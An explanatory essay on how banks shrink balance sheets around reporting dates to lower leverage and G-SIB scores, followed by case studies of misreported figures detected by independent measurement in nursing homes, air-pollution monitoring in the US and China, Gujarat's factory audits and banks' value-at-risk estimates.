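The volume of two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, that of one-week repos five or six days before, and that of overnight repos only in the last two days. A one-week repo made six trading days before the date will have ended by then, while one made four days before will still be on the balance sheet. So some borrowers or lenders were avoiding repos that would still be open on the reporting date.

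Lenders could again have caused this, since a fund that needs its cash on 31 December will also avoid a loan that runs into January. The interest rate helps to tell whether it was the lenders or the banks that pulled back. If lenders had withdrawn, banks would have had to pay more to borrow, but the rate fell together with the volume, as one would expect if the banks no longer wanted the money.

Bassi and colleagues then compared banks with different reasons to shrink. Banks whose leverage ratios were in the bottom half of the sample cut their repo by €1.7 billion more at quarter-ends than banks in the top half, and by a further €2.3 billion at year-ends. G-SIBs cut by €2.7 billion more than other banks at quarter-ends, and by a further €4.9 billion at year-ends, when the G-SIB score also counts. Banks with low risk-weighted capital ratios behaved no differently from the rest, which is consistent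 with regulatory motives because cutting repo would not have helped them. However, customer demand could still explain part of these differences, since a bank with many hedge fund clients might have both a low leverage ratio and an unusually seasonal business.

### Quarter-end figures and daily averages

European banks can calculate their leverage ratio from their positions on the last day of the quarter, while banks in some other places, including the United States, have to use averages. Aldasoro, Ehlers and Eren found that European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks that had to average over daily positions (described in Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024, *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*). Both groups were dealing in the same markets on the same dates, so seasonal effects alone cannot explain the difference. Munyan likewise found that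 American banks, which report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, hardly cut their tri-party borrowing at quarter-end.

The banks in these comparisons differ in more than the reporting rule, but some older evidence comes from within one country. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) cite research by Allen and Saunders on American banks in the late 1970s and the 1980s. Those banks also adjusted their balance sheets around reporting dates, but much of the window-dressing of capital ratios disappeared once the calculation relied more on quarterly averages.

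The modern leverage ratio may not be the main reason for the repo pattern. Bostrom and colleagues note that dealers were already window-dressing in the tri-party market before the ratio existed, and that similar behaviour appears at many month-ends when European banks do not have to calculate it. They think different dealers are probably reacting to different rules. Munyan's data also start years before the present ratio. Even without that ratio, a bank in 2008 could want to look less indebted to investors who read its quarterly accounts. The evidence that banks respond to the reporting date is therefore stronger than the evidence about which number they are trying to improve.

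### Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, also used repo to report lower leverage at quarter-ends, but it did so by accounting for the deals as sales. In an ordinary repo, the bank keeps the securities on its balance sheet because it has promised to buy them back. Under a programme called Repo 105, Lehman handed over about $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. Munyan explains that Lehman accepted these poor terms so that it could count the deals as "true sales", which removed the securities from its accounts even though it still had a contract to buy them back.

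The foreign dealers in Munyan's data seem to have actually sold their securities or ended their loans. They usually bought similar securities again in the new quarter, but he found no obligation to do so, and no sign that they were giving up extra collateral as Lehman had. Such a dealer was therefore smaller on 31 March. Lehman still had the same commitments and had only reclassified them, so Repo 105 combined reclassification with the timing of window-dressing.

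### How the G-SIB score works

Each reduction in a bank's balance sheet improves its leverage ratio a little. The G-SIB score has thresholds, so lowering it by a few points can be worth billions of euros to a bank just above a threshold and nothing to a bank further away.

The international version now has 13 indicators, one more than before, in five categories that each count for 20%.

| Category | Indicators and their weights |
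|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, as in the leverage ratio (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%), liabilities (10%) |
| Links to other financial firms | Assets (6.67%), liabilities (6.67%), securities issued (6.67%) |
| Complexity | Notional amount of privately traded derivatives (6.67%), hard-to-value "Level 3" assets (6.67%), securities held for trading or available for sale (6.67%) |
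| Services that others would find hard to replace | Assets held for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |

The indicators for payments, underwriting and trading volume measure business over time. The other ten, which make up nearly 87% of the score, come from the balance sheet on the last day of the bank's financial year.

For each indicator, the Basel Committee divides a bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. The bank's score is the weighted average of these shares in basis points, or hundredths of 1%. A bank with 130 points or more is a G-SIB. Its surcharge is 1% of its risk-weighted assets from 130 to 229 points, 1.5% from 230 to 329, and 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the next three bands.

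Suppose a bank has 6% of the sample's derivatives by notional amount. That indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so it adds $0.06\times 0.0667=0.004$, or 40 basis points, to the bank's score. The other indicators add 194, for a score of 234 and a surcharge of 1.5%. In December the bank cuts its derivatives by 15%. This lowers the indicator's contribution to 34 points, the score to 228, and the surcharge to 1%. (The cut also makes the sample total slightly smaller, so the exact reduction is 5.7 points.) If the bank has risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it needs €2.5 billion less capital.

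GFMA, IIF and ISDA's *Consultation response Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, a submission by three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, puts the sample's total notional amount at about €611 trillion, so each point corresponds to €916 billion and the bank has to remove about €5.5 trillion. But notional amounts are far larger than what the parties could lose, and compression can remove trillions of euros of notional.

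Because the score is relative, it also depends on what other banks do. If every bank cut its derivatives by 15%, all the shares would stay the same and no bank would gain. If every bank except this one did so, its share would rise from 6% to 7% and its score from 234 to almost 241. Window-dressing by some banks gives the rest a reason to do the same.

American G-SIBs calculate this score and a second one, called method 2, and must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Method 2 uses fixed coefficients instead of market shares, so a bank's score depends only on its own figures. It also replaces the last category in the table with short-term funding.

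### Did the score cause the year-end falls?

Banks' derivatives dip at the end of the year, but so does a lot of their other business, so Naylor and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the G-SIB score from other year-end effects. They had confidential quarterly data on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions, from the start of 2010 to the middle of 2022. These banks held about 97% of the world's privately traded derivatives by notional amount, and 24 of them had been G-SIBs in at least one year.

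They measured window-dressing by comparing the fourth quarter with the quarters on either side:

$$W=\frac{(Q_3-Q_4)+(Q_1-Q_4)}{\tfrac12\,(Q_3+Q_1)},$$

where $Q_1$ is the first quarter of the next year. Since 2016, when the surcharges began to apply, $W$ has averaged 9% across all banks. It was 14% for banks with large trading businesses, 18% for those of them whose G-SIB surcharge was at least as high as the separate surcharge for domestic importance, and 22% for the ten of these that were usually just below a boundary. Those ten banks held almost half of the world's derivatives.

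Banks just above a boundary cut much less than those just below it, even though a small cut could take them into the cheaper band. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expect their supervisors to move them back to the higher band, which supervisors have the discretion to do.

These averages do not show what caused what, so the main test is a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which estimates a policy's effect as the difference between how much two groups changed after it began. The first group was 15 banks that were no more than 40 points below a boundary in most years. The second was the other 55, which were above a boundary or far from one. Before 2016, $W$ was about 5% in both groups. Afterwards it stayed about the same in the second group, while in the first it rose to more than 20% in 2019 and then fell to nearly 15%.

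Naylor and colleagues estimated that the rules increased window-dressing by 8 percentage points among banks just below a boundary, after adjusting for size, type of business, capital, country and which surcharge was binding. These banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in mid-2022, so 8% is roughly €30 trillion a year, or 5% of the world total. That would be about half of the year-end fall.

Any other cause of this result would have to reduce business at year-end, affect mainly the banks just below a boundary, and have started in about 2016. Christmas meets only the first condition. So does a tax or levy based on year-end figures, unless it happened to fall mainly on those 15 banks. The other 55 banks did not expand in December to take over the business, so the activity seems to have disappeared temporarily rather than moved elsewhere.

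The €30 trillion figure is less certain than the existence of an effect. Naylor and colleagues treat $W$ as the percentage fall in a bank's derivatives, but the printed formula gives twice that. If a bank goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100, the fall is 10% but $W$ is 20%. If they used the printed formula, the euro figure should be half as large. They also tried three measures that do give the simple percentage fall, and these produced effects of 6, 6 and 8 points, or about €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The estimate that the rules explain half of the fall does not depend on which formula they used, because the doubling would affect both sides of the comparison.

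The result also depends on which banks count as close to a boundary.

| Banks counted as close to a boundary | Estimated effect on $W$ (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 points below | 8 | Yes |
| 0 to 30 points below | 12 | Yes |
| From 25 below to 5 above | 8 | Yes |
| From 25 below to 25 above | 4 | No |
| From 20 below to 15 above | 0 | No |

The effect disappears as the group includes more banks above the boundary, as would be expected if those banks have little reason to cut. But Naylor and colleagues chose the 40-point range after seeing where window-dressing was heavy, so the first row is not an independent test of that explanation.

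The banks stay in the same group throughout, even when their scores change. There were 16 banks just below a boundary in 2017 and only seven in 2021. The yearly estimates are significant for 2017, 2018 and 2019, but the 2020 and 2021 estimates, at about 5 points, are not. Some of the banks in the first group no longer had much to gain by then, which would make the measured effect too small.

The comparison is also circular, because the scores that put a bank in the first group already reflect its year-end cuts. A bank might be just below a boundary because it cut its derivatives to get there. This could distort the size of the estimate, but banks cutting for unrelated reasons seem unlikely to keep ending up just under a boundary.

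For repo, the estimated effect was 13 points, but it was significant only at the 10% level, and not significant when the sample included only the larger banks. In the raw data, banks far from a boundary even cut their repo more than banks just below one. Naylor and colleagues were therefore more cautious about repo, and suggested that quarterly figures may be too coarse for a market in which banks can change their positions overnight.

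The full study by Bassi and colleagues includes a sharper test. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a boundary cut the repos that would appear on the year-end balance sheet and kept the ones that would not, while G-SIBs further away kept both, as one would expect from the incentives the score creates. But the test covered only six banks, three in each group, and had no data from before the surcharges.

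### How much capital banks avoided

Garcia and colleagues examined what would have happened if supervisors had calculated the scores at another time of year. They used quarterly supervisory data from the end of 2014 to the start of 2020 to reconstruct approximate scores for 166 EU banks in each quarter.

Scores fell at year-end by about 5 points on average across all the banks, by nearly 20 on average for G-SIBs, and by more than 70 for some G-SIBs. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year. The falls kept three of them from being classed as G-SIBs and put the other ten in a lower band. Several dropped into a lower band repeatedly. Together, the 13 banks saved about €31 billion of capital a year, or 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets.

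The true effect may be larger, because Garcia and colleagues compared the end of December with the ends of other quarters, when banks were also reducing their repo. It may also be smaller, because a bank's score is relative to other banks, and they could not observe how much banks outside the EU shrank. They tested several assumptions about these banks. Even when they assumed that many were window-dressing, several European G-SIBs still moved into a lower band at year-end.

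The calculation does not show why the banks shrank. Taxes, deposit insurance fees and customers' own year-end plans could all have contributed. A supervisor checking whether the surcharges are right hardly needs to know the cause, because a score from an unrepresentative day is misleading regardless. But the cause is very important for predicting what banks would do under a different rule.

Garcia and colleagues found some signs of intent. G-SIBs with less capital to spare shrank more. A lower G-SIB score would not have lowered the capital requirement for G-SIBs whose domestic surcharge was at least as high as their G-SIB surcharge, and these banks behaved like large banks that are not G-SIBs.

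Banks also differ in what they cut. The European G-SIBs reduced almost every category, especially loans to and from other financial firms and derivatives. The American G-SIBs mainly cut derivatives, whose notional amount fell by 13.4% in the fourth quarter. None of the other changes that Berry and colleagues reported, including a 0.8% fall in total exposures, was statistically significant.

Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, compared G-SIBs with other large international banks over eight years. The G-SIBs reduced their exposures about twice as much as the other banks at year-end, then increased them about twice as much at the start of the next year. If the G-SIBs were becoming safer, one would expect them to stay smaller in January. The difference between the two groups was clearest among G-SIBs close to a boundary and those that already had a high surcharge.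 The exposures studied included total assets, Level 3 assets and derivatives, according to Pliszka and Schlam's *How the design of own funds requirements can influence banks' behaviour* (2024).

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal for narrower bands and more averaging, notes that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. The timing suggests that some banks shrink temporarily, since a bank that had shrunk permanently would be just as close to the boundary in June.

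Migueis and Peirce (2025), also at the Federal Reserve, found only limited evidence that G-SIBs manage their activities to avoid higher surcharges. Internationally, banks near a threshold grew more slowly in a few areas, such as underwriting and borrowing from other financial firms. American banks near a threshold showed some sign of slower growth in trading securities and short-term funding. The studies do not necessarily contradict each other, because slower growth is different from a dip that reverses by March. The short-term funding figure is a yearly average, so a bank that wants to lower it has to borrow less for much of the year, which is closer to what the rule was for.

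### The industry's objections

GFMA, IIF and ISDA do not accept that Naylor and colleagues have shown window-dressing in either derivatives or repo. One statistical objection, which is correct and which Naylor and colleagues had already acknowledged, is that the repo result misses the usual 5% standard of significance. Another is that the derivatives model explains too little of the variation between banks (13% in the main version). This objection is weaker, because a low figure means that many other things affect a bank's derivatives at year-end, but the estimate is wrong only if one of them changed in about 2016 and mainly affected banks just below a boundary.

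The associations also attribute the falls to customers. Investors reduce their risk before the holidays, lenders recall their bonds, and governments issue less debt in December, so there is less to finance. Kotomin and Winters had earlier argued that bank balance sheets shrink because customers want to hold cash at year-end. Seasonal behaviour probably explains a good part of the year-end fall, and Naylor and colleagues attribute only half of the fall in derivatives to the score. But these seasonal patterns existed before 2016, and it is not obvious why customers of banks at 225 points would be more seasonal than those of banks at 260.

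Part of the customer explanation supports the view that banks are window-dressing. The associations say that banks charge more for repo over year-end because of the specific costs of having a large balance sheet at that time, and that the higher prices reduce demand. If those costs come from the capital rules, banks are window-dressing by raising prices instead of turning customers away.

For derivatives, they say that interest rate swaps often last for years, so a bank cannot cut them in December without upsetting clients. They also say that banks regularly compress their derivatives, that European law requires large users to consider doing so, and that compression makes the system less complex. The second point weakens the first, because compression can reduce the notional amount while clients keep the protection they paid for.

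Compression is still a problem for this measure. Suppose a bank permanently reduces its derivatives from 100 to 90 in the fourth quarter. Its $W$ is 10.5%, about half what it would be if the derivatives came back in the first quarter. The measure therefore counts some lasting reductions as window-dressing. The rebound that Pliszka and Schlam observed suggests that much of the fall is temporary, but a study tracking individual contracts could show how much.

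Finally, the associations argue that the score is too insensitive to be worth managing. To lower it by one point, a bank must cut €51 billion of total exposures or €916 billion of derivatives, and the cut has less effect if other banks also shrink. This argument is weaker for banks near a boundary, since a bank at 232 needs to lower its score by only three points. The banks just below a boundary in Naylor and colleagues' study had an average of €19 trillion of derivatives each, so lowering the score by one point would mean cutting about 5% of the average bank's derivatives. Window-dressing by competitors also raises the score of any bank that does not take part, so it can be a reason to shrink even if it makes each euro of shrinking less effective.

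### What it costs the markets

When large dealers leave a market for a few days, their customers have to trade with someone else or pay more. Munyan found that dealers sold American agency bonds (issued by bodies such as Fannie Mae) heavily in the last days of the quarter and bought them back as soon as the next quarter began, which affected trading conditions. In September 2013 the Federal Reserve began a programme that let the money market funds that had been unable to place $20 billion lend to it instead, and they lent it more whenever the dealers withdrew.

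The direct cost to borrowers has recently been small. Bostrom and colleagues report that the gap between the main American repo rate and the rate on the Federal Reserve's programme reached as much as 25 basis points in September and December 2024. Because rates are annual, that gap amounts to about $7,000 on a $1 billion overnight loan. They did not consider the recent jumps disruptive or particularly costly.

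The American repo rate rises at quarter-ends, but Bassi and colleagues found that the euro rate falls. Both can happen when dealers, who borrow cash from those who have it and lend it to those who need it, do less of this business. Lenders then have fewer places to put their money and may have to accept a lower rate, while hedge funds have fewer places to borrow and may have to pay a higher one.

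The harm also depends on market conditions. Foreign dealers' quarter-end cuts in tri-party borrowing stayed about the same size for three years, but the jumps in American repo rates grew as cash became scarcer. The jumps had also grown as cash became scarcer in late 2018 and 2019, before the Federal Reserve added reserves in response to the September 2019 strains in the repo market. A shock on a reporting date would hit a market that some of the largest dealers have just left. Bostrom and colleagues think the jumps may grow again as reserves decline, and suggest that the Federal Reserve watch them as a sign of how scarce reserves have become.

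## Reported figures checked against independent measurement

Researchers detect false figures, as distinct from window-dressed figures that are true, by comparing what a firm or official reported with a second measurement of the same thing, such as payroll records, satellite data or readings from unannounced factory visits.

Two honest measurements can disagree, for instance because they were taken on different days or in different places. Disagreements suggest gaming only if most of them favor whoever reported the figures and no difference in method explains them.

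### Nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest US public health insurance programmes, rates nursing homes from one to five stars, based partly on how many staff they have. Homes used to report their own staffing figures, which covered about two weeks before their annual inspection. In 2016 CMS began collecting daily figures from payrolls, and it has used them in the ratings since April 2018, according to VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

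Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, compared nursing homes' own figures for staff time per resident with payroll figures. Kacik (2019) reported in *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* that the homes' figures were higher 70% of the time. If the homes had only been careless, one would expect their figures to be too high about as often as too low.

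The 70% measures how often the figures were higher, but not by how much. A home could have produced a gap without lying, by bringing in extra nurses when it expected the inspectors and reporting their hours truthfully, which would be window-dressing. Daily payroll records make both false reporting and window-dressing harder, because a home would have to employ the extra nurses all year or falsify its payroll.

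In *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, Lagasse reported that payroll data showed more than half of homes reaching the staffing level CMS expected, given their residents' needs, on less than 20% of days. Staffing also varied between days in ways that even an accurate average would hide. Williams, Zheng and White (2019), in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*, found that about 15,650 homes provided an average of 3.85 hours of staff time per resident per day, including 0.66 hours from registered nurses. Total staffing was 17% lower at weekends, and registered nurses' time was 38% lower. That works out at roughly 44 minutes of a registered nurse's time per resident on a weekday and 28 minutes on a Saturday or Sunday. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* reported that, at an average home, each worker cared for nearly twice as many residents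 on the worst-staffed days as on the best-staffed days.

In 2018 CMS attached a consequence to one of the new figures by announcing that a home with at least seven days in a quarter without any registered nurse would drop to one star for staffing. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, found that 27% fewer homes reported days with no registered nurse after the announcement, but 7% more reported days on which a registered nurse was present for less than the required eight hours. The new rule penalised only days with no nurse, so a home could avoid the downgrade by having a nurse come in for an hour. HHS OIG noted that CMS did not use the payroll data to enforce the eight-hour requirement at the time. The inspector general still saw an overall improvement in staffing. The two percentages do not show how many homes went from no nurse to a short visit, or how many would have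 changed their staffing anyway.

Payroll records show that a nurse was in the building but not whether she attended to any residents. Official measures of staff turnover, which use the same records, miss a growing group of short-term workers, according to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*. Payroll records also don't measure residents' health. Grabowski told McKnight's, in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, that homes still reported most of the other published quality measures themselves, and that CMS rarely audited figures such as the rate of bedsores.

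### Air pollution on days when nobody measures it

American counties have to keep airborne particles below federal limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites collect particles on filters that somebody has to fetch and analyse, so measuring every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure every sixth day and publishes the year's dates in advance.

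Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day. From 2001 to 2013, the air contained about 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from each other.

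Hardly anything else in nature or business runs on a six-day cycle, so the gap between measuring days and other days is unusually good evidence of gaming. Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar but with no limit to meet. When 490 monitors on the six-day schedule closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the former measuring days and hardly changed on the rest. Polluters therefore seem to have been cutting back on measuring days without making up for it later.

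The gap was concentrated where the threshold model predicts it. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the limit for the annual average, and there was no gap when the level had been far below that limit.

The gap matters little for an average site but more for one near the limit. A site that measures every sixth day misses five days out of six, so a gap of 1.6% makes its recorded average about 1.3% too low. With a gap of 7%, a site that recorded an average of 15 would have a true average of about 15.9, assuming that ground-level pollution changes in proportion to what the satellite detects.

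Factories have little reason to clean up for a monitor that measures a whole county, unless somebody coordinates them. Zou found signs that local governments did some of this coordinating. Many issue public warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less, and they have discretion over when to issue them. Across 346 cities and other areas, they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which accounts for around 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can move work from one day to another more easily than a coal power station that runs around the clock.

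Zou could not trace the drop in pollution to particular factories because the satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured the whole column of air above squares ten kilometres wide.

At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found gaming around some of those sites far from a daily monitor. Measuring more often therefore seems to help. Random dates would be another solution, but fieldwork for the filters has to be planned, and a local government that knew the dates could pass them on.

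Local officials can also turn a monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether monitors stopped working on days when local governments had forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate was 33% lower on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. When readings from polluted days are missing, the average can be misleading even if every recorded reading is correct.

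Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised the predictable conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, so repeating the test would have given the same low result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. As with window-dressing, the measured figure was real but temporary, though what Volkswagen did was plainly illegal.

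### What changed when Chinese monitors reported automatically

In China, local officials had more direct control over the figures. Their promotion depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include air quality. Their own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government without outside checks. They could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number.

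The central government then had cities connect their monitors to a system that sent it readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The reported level of PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The rise was equal to 35% of the average after the switch, and roughly half of the lower figures that cities had reported before it.

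Satellite measurements show no jump on that date, so the air did not get worse. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 also stayed the same. But besides the transmission, the data requirements changed. A station now needed 20 hours of readings instead of 12 to report a daily average, and 27 days instead of five to report a monthly one. Some of the jump in reported PM10 could therefore come from hours that officials had previously been allowed to leave out, rather than from false numbers. Leaving out hours was still gaming if officials chose the dirtiest ones.

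Cities could switch before their deadline, and half of those in the first wave did. An official who had misreported pollution might have chosen a season when it was falling anyway. Greenstone and colleagues therefore also reported results for the cities that switched on the deadline, which presumably had not picked their date for this reason.

The size of the jump varied widely between cities. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimates an increase in more than 70% of cities, with statistically significant estimates in 33. In 12 of the 33, the increase was more than 75 micrograms. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer cities and in cities that were actually more polluted. A central government could not have corrected the old figures by adding 35 micrograms to each, because the most polluted cities would still have looked too clean.

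Earlier researchers had looked for bunching instead. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) studied the daily figures from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported suspicious PM10 levels at the cut-off for an officially good "blue-sky day". Suspicious reporting was more common on days when it was hardest to detect. Their test needs no second measurement, but it can only find manipulation near the cut-off, so it would miss a city that took 35 micrograms off every reading.

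In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began to publish its own hourly readings of fine particles, and American consulates in four other cities followed. Greenstone and colleagues write that these readings were typically higher than the official figures, which the public came to doubt as a result. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) describes a later comparison by Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann, who found statistically significant differences between the American and local stations in five cities. However, readings from different parts of a city can differ without any manipulation. Greenstone and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing readings from the same station.

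### Who pays the auditor

A regulator that cannot install automatic monitors can use auditors instead. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the state's pollution control board.

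The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the scheme, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

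Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
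- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 40,000 or 35,000, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took repeat readings at factories under the old rules. The auditors of these factories had not known that this might happen. The largest discrepancies included those for suspended particles from boiler chimneys, for which the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

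| Particle readings at factories under the old rules | Auditors | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The audit reports bunch just under the limit, and the repeat readings help explain why. If factories were cleaning up exactly as much as they had to, the repeat readings would have bunched there too, and they did not. The repeat readings also included more very low values than the audits did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who has not measured anything finds it easier to write down a figure just under the limit than to document a very clean chimney. The invented figures therefore overstated pollution at some clean factories as well as understating it at many dirty ones.

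At factories under the old rules, auditors reported that 84% of readings across all pollutants met the limits, but 56% of repeat readings did. The new rules cut this gap of about 29 percentage points by roughly 80% but did not eliminate false reports. For chimney particles, 39% of audit readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so better auditors were not the reason for the improvement.

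The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but two findings offer some clues. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, though the researchers did not randomise the timing of that change. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if engineers had recently checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an unmonitored auditor could keep the money or pass some of it back to the factory.

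About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

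Yet the share of readings that met the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories had cleaned up, but many remained above the limit. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a violation was at most one and a half times the limit. How much factories cleaned up therefore seems to have depended on the board's actual penalties rather than on the legal limit, which determined what auditors wrote down.

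Factories knew the audit dates in advance under both sets of rules, so they could have switched on their filters just for the day. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the checks might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call the figures "far from definitive".

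### Banks' own estimates of their risk

A bank's capital requirement for its trading business depends partly on its own estimate of how much it could lose. This estimate, called *value at risk*, is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day when it loses more than the estimate is called an *exception*. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

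Exceptions measure the accuracy of a bank's reported value at risk rather than the bank's riskiness, because a riskier bank should report a higher value at risk and so have no more exceptions than a safer one. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected exceptions from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected number. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

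The financial crisis could explain the middle figure without any dishonesty, since all banks might have underestimated how volatile markets would become. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Banks that are short of capital have the most to gain from a low risk estimate, because raising new capital is expensive for them.

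They estimate that this corresponds to reporting a value at risk about 20% too low. This can be checked by assuming that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, which makes the correct value at risk 2.33 standard deviations. A bank that reports 20% less reports 1.86, and its losses exceed that on about 3% of days instead of 1%, or twice a quarter instead of 0.63 times.

Regulators anticipated that banks might underreport their risk, so they raise the capital requirement when a bank's losses exceed its reported value at risk too often. The requirement is at least three times the bank's average value at risk, scaled up from one day to ten. The multiplier starts to rise at five such exceptions in a year and reaches four at ten. Suppose a bank's true one-day value at risk is €10 million, which gives a requirement of €95 million. If the bank reports €8 million, it needs only €76 million.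 Even if it later pays the maximum penalty, its requirement on the same reported figure rises to €101 million, only €6 million more than if it had reported accurately. By then it may be able to raise capital more cheaply, or it may have been lucky and escaped detection.

The fifth exception also brings closer scrutiny of the bank's model, so a bank has more reason to be careful just below this threshold than after crossing it. Begley and colleagues found that banks on course to stay below it averaged 0.28 exceptions in the following quarter, against 2.38 for those on course to exceed it. They interpret this as a response to the threshold. But the second group had only 24 observations, and exceptions tend to cluster because market turbulence tends to last, as do flaws in a model until someone fixes them. The gap remains in further tests that account for market-wide turbulence and lasting differences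 between banks, but with so small a sample, these tests cannot rule out that some banks' models got worse just as their capital ran low.

The second measurement is not fully independent in this case. Market movements determine how much a bank loses, but the banks themselves disclosed how often their losses had exceeded their estimates. Begley and colleagues also could not examine the banks' models. They found that when a bank had less equity, its reported risk responded less to recent market volatility, which suggests that it was choosing more convenient assumptions.

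Loans shared by several banks allow a cleaner comparison because the banks are all estimating the same borrower's risk. *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* reports that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates than other banks sharing the same loan, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. The estimates from banks with less capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices, as one would expect if they contained less information.

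### Which checks made figures more accurate

In nearly all these cases, the people who produced the figure had a stake in it. That made misreporting possible, but the pressure they were under better explains why some misreported much more than others. Gaming was worst in American counties near the pollution limit, in the more polluted Chinese cities and in banks that were short of capital. A regulator that checks a random sample of all firms will therefore miss much of the gaming it could find by checking more often where an honest figure would harm whoever reports it.

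The kind of check also seems to affect which kind of gaming people choose.

| Case | Check on the figure | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Very little | Invented readings |
| Chinese cities before automation | Very little | Lowered readings or left them out |
| American counties | Real measurement on published dates | Polluted less on those dates |
| Volkswagen | Real measurement under known conditions | Polluted less under those conditions |
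| Banks' trading risk | Comparison with later losses | Reported low estimates when capital was scarce |

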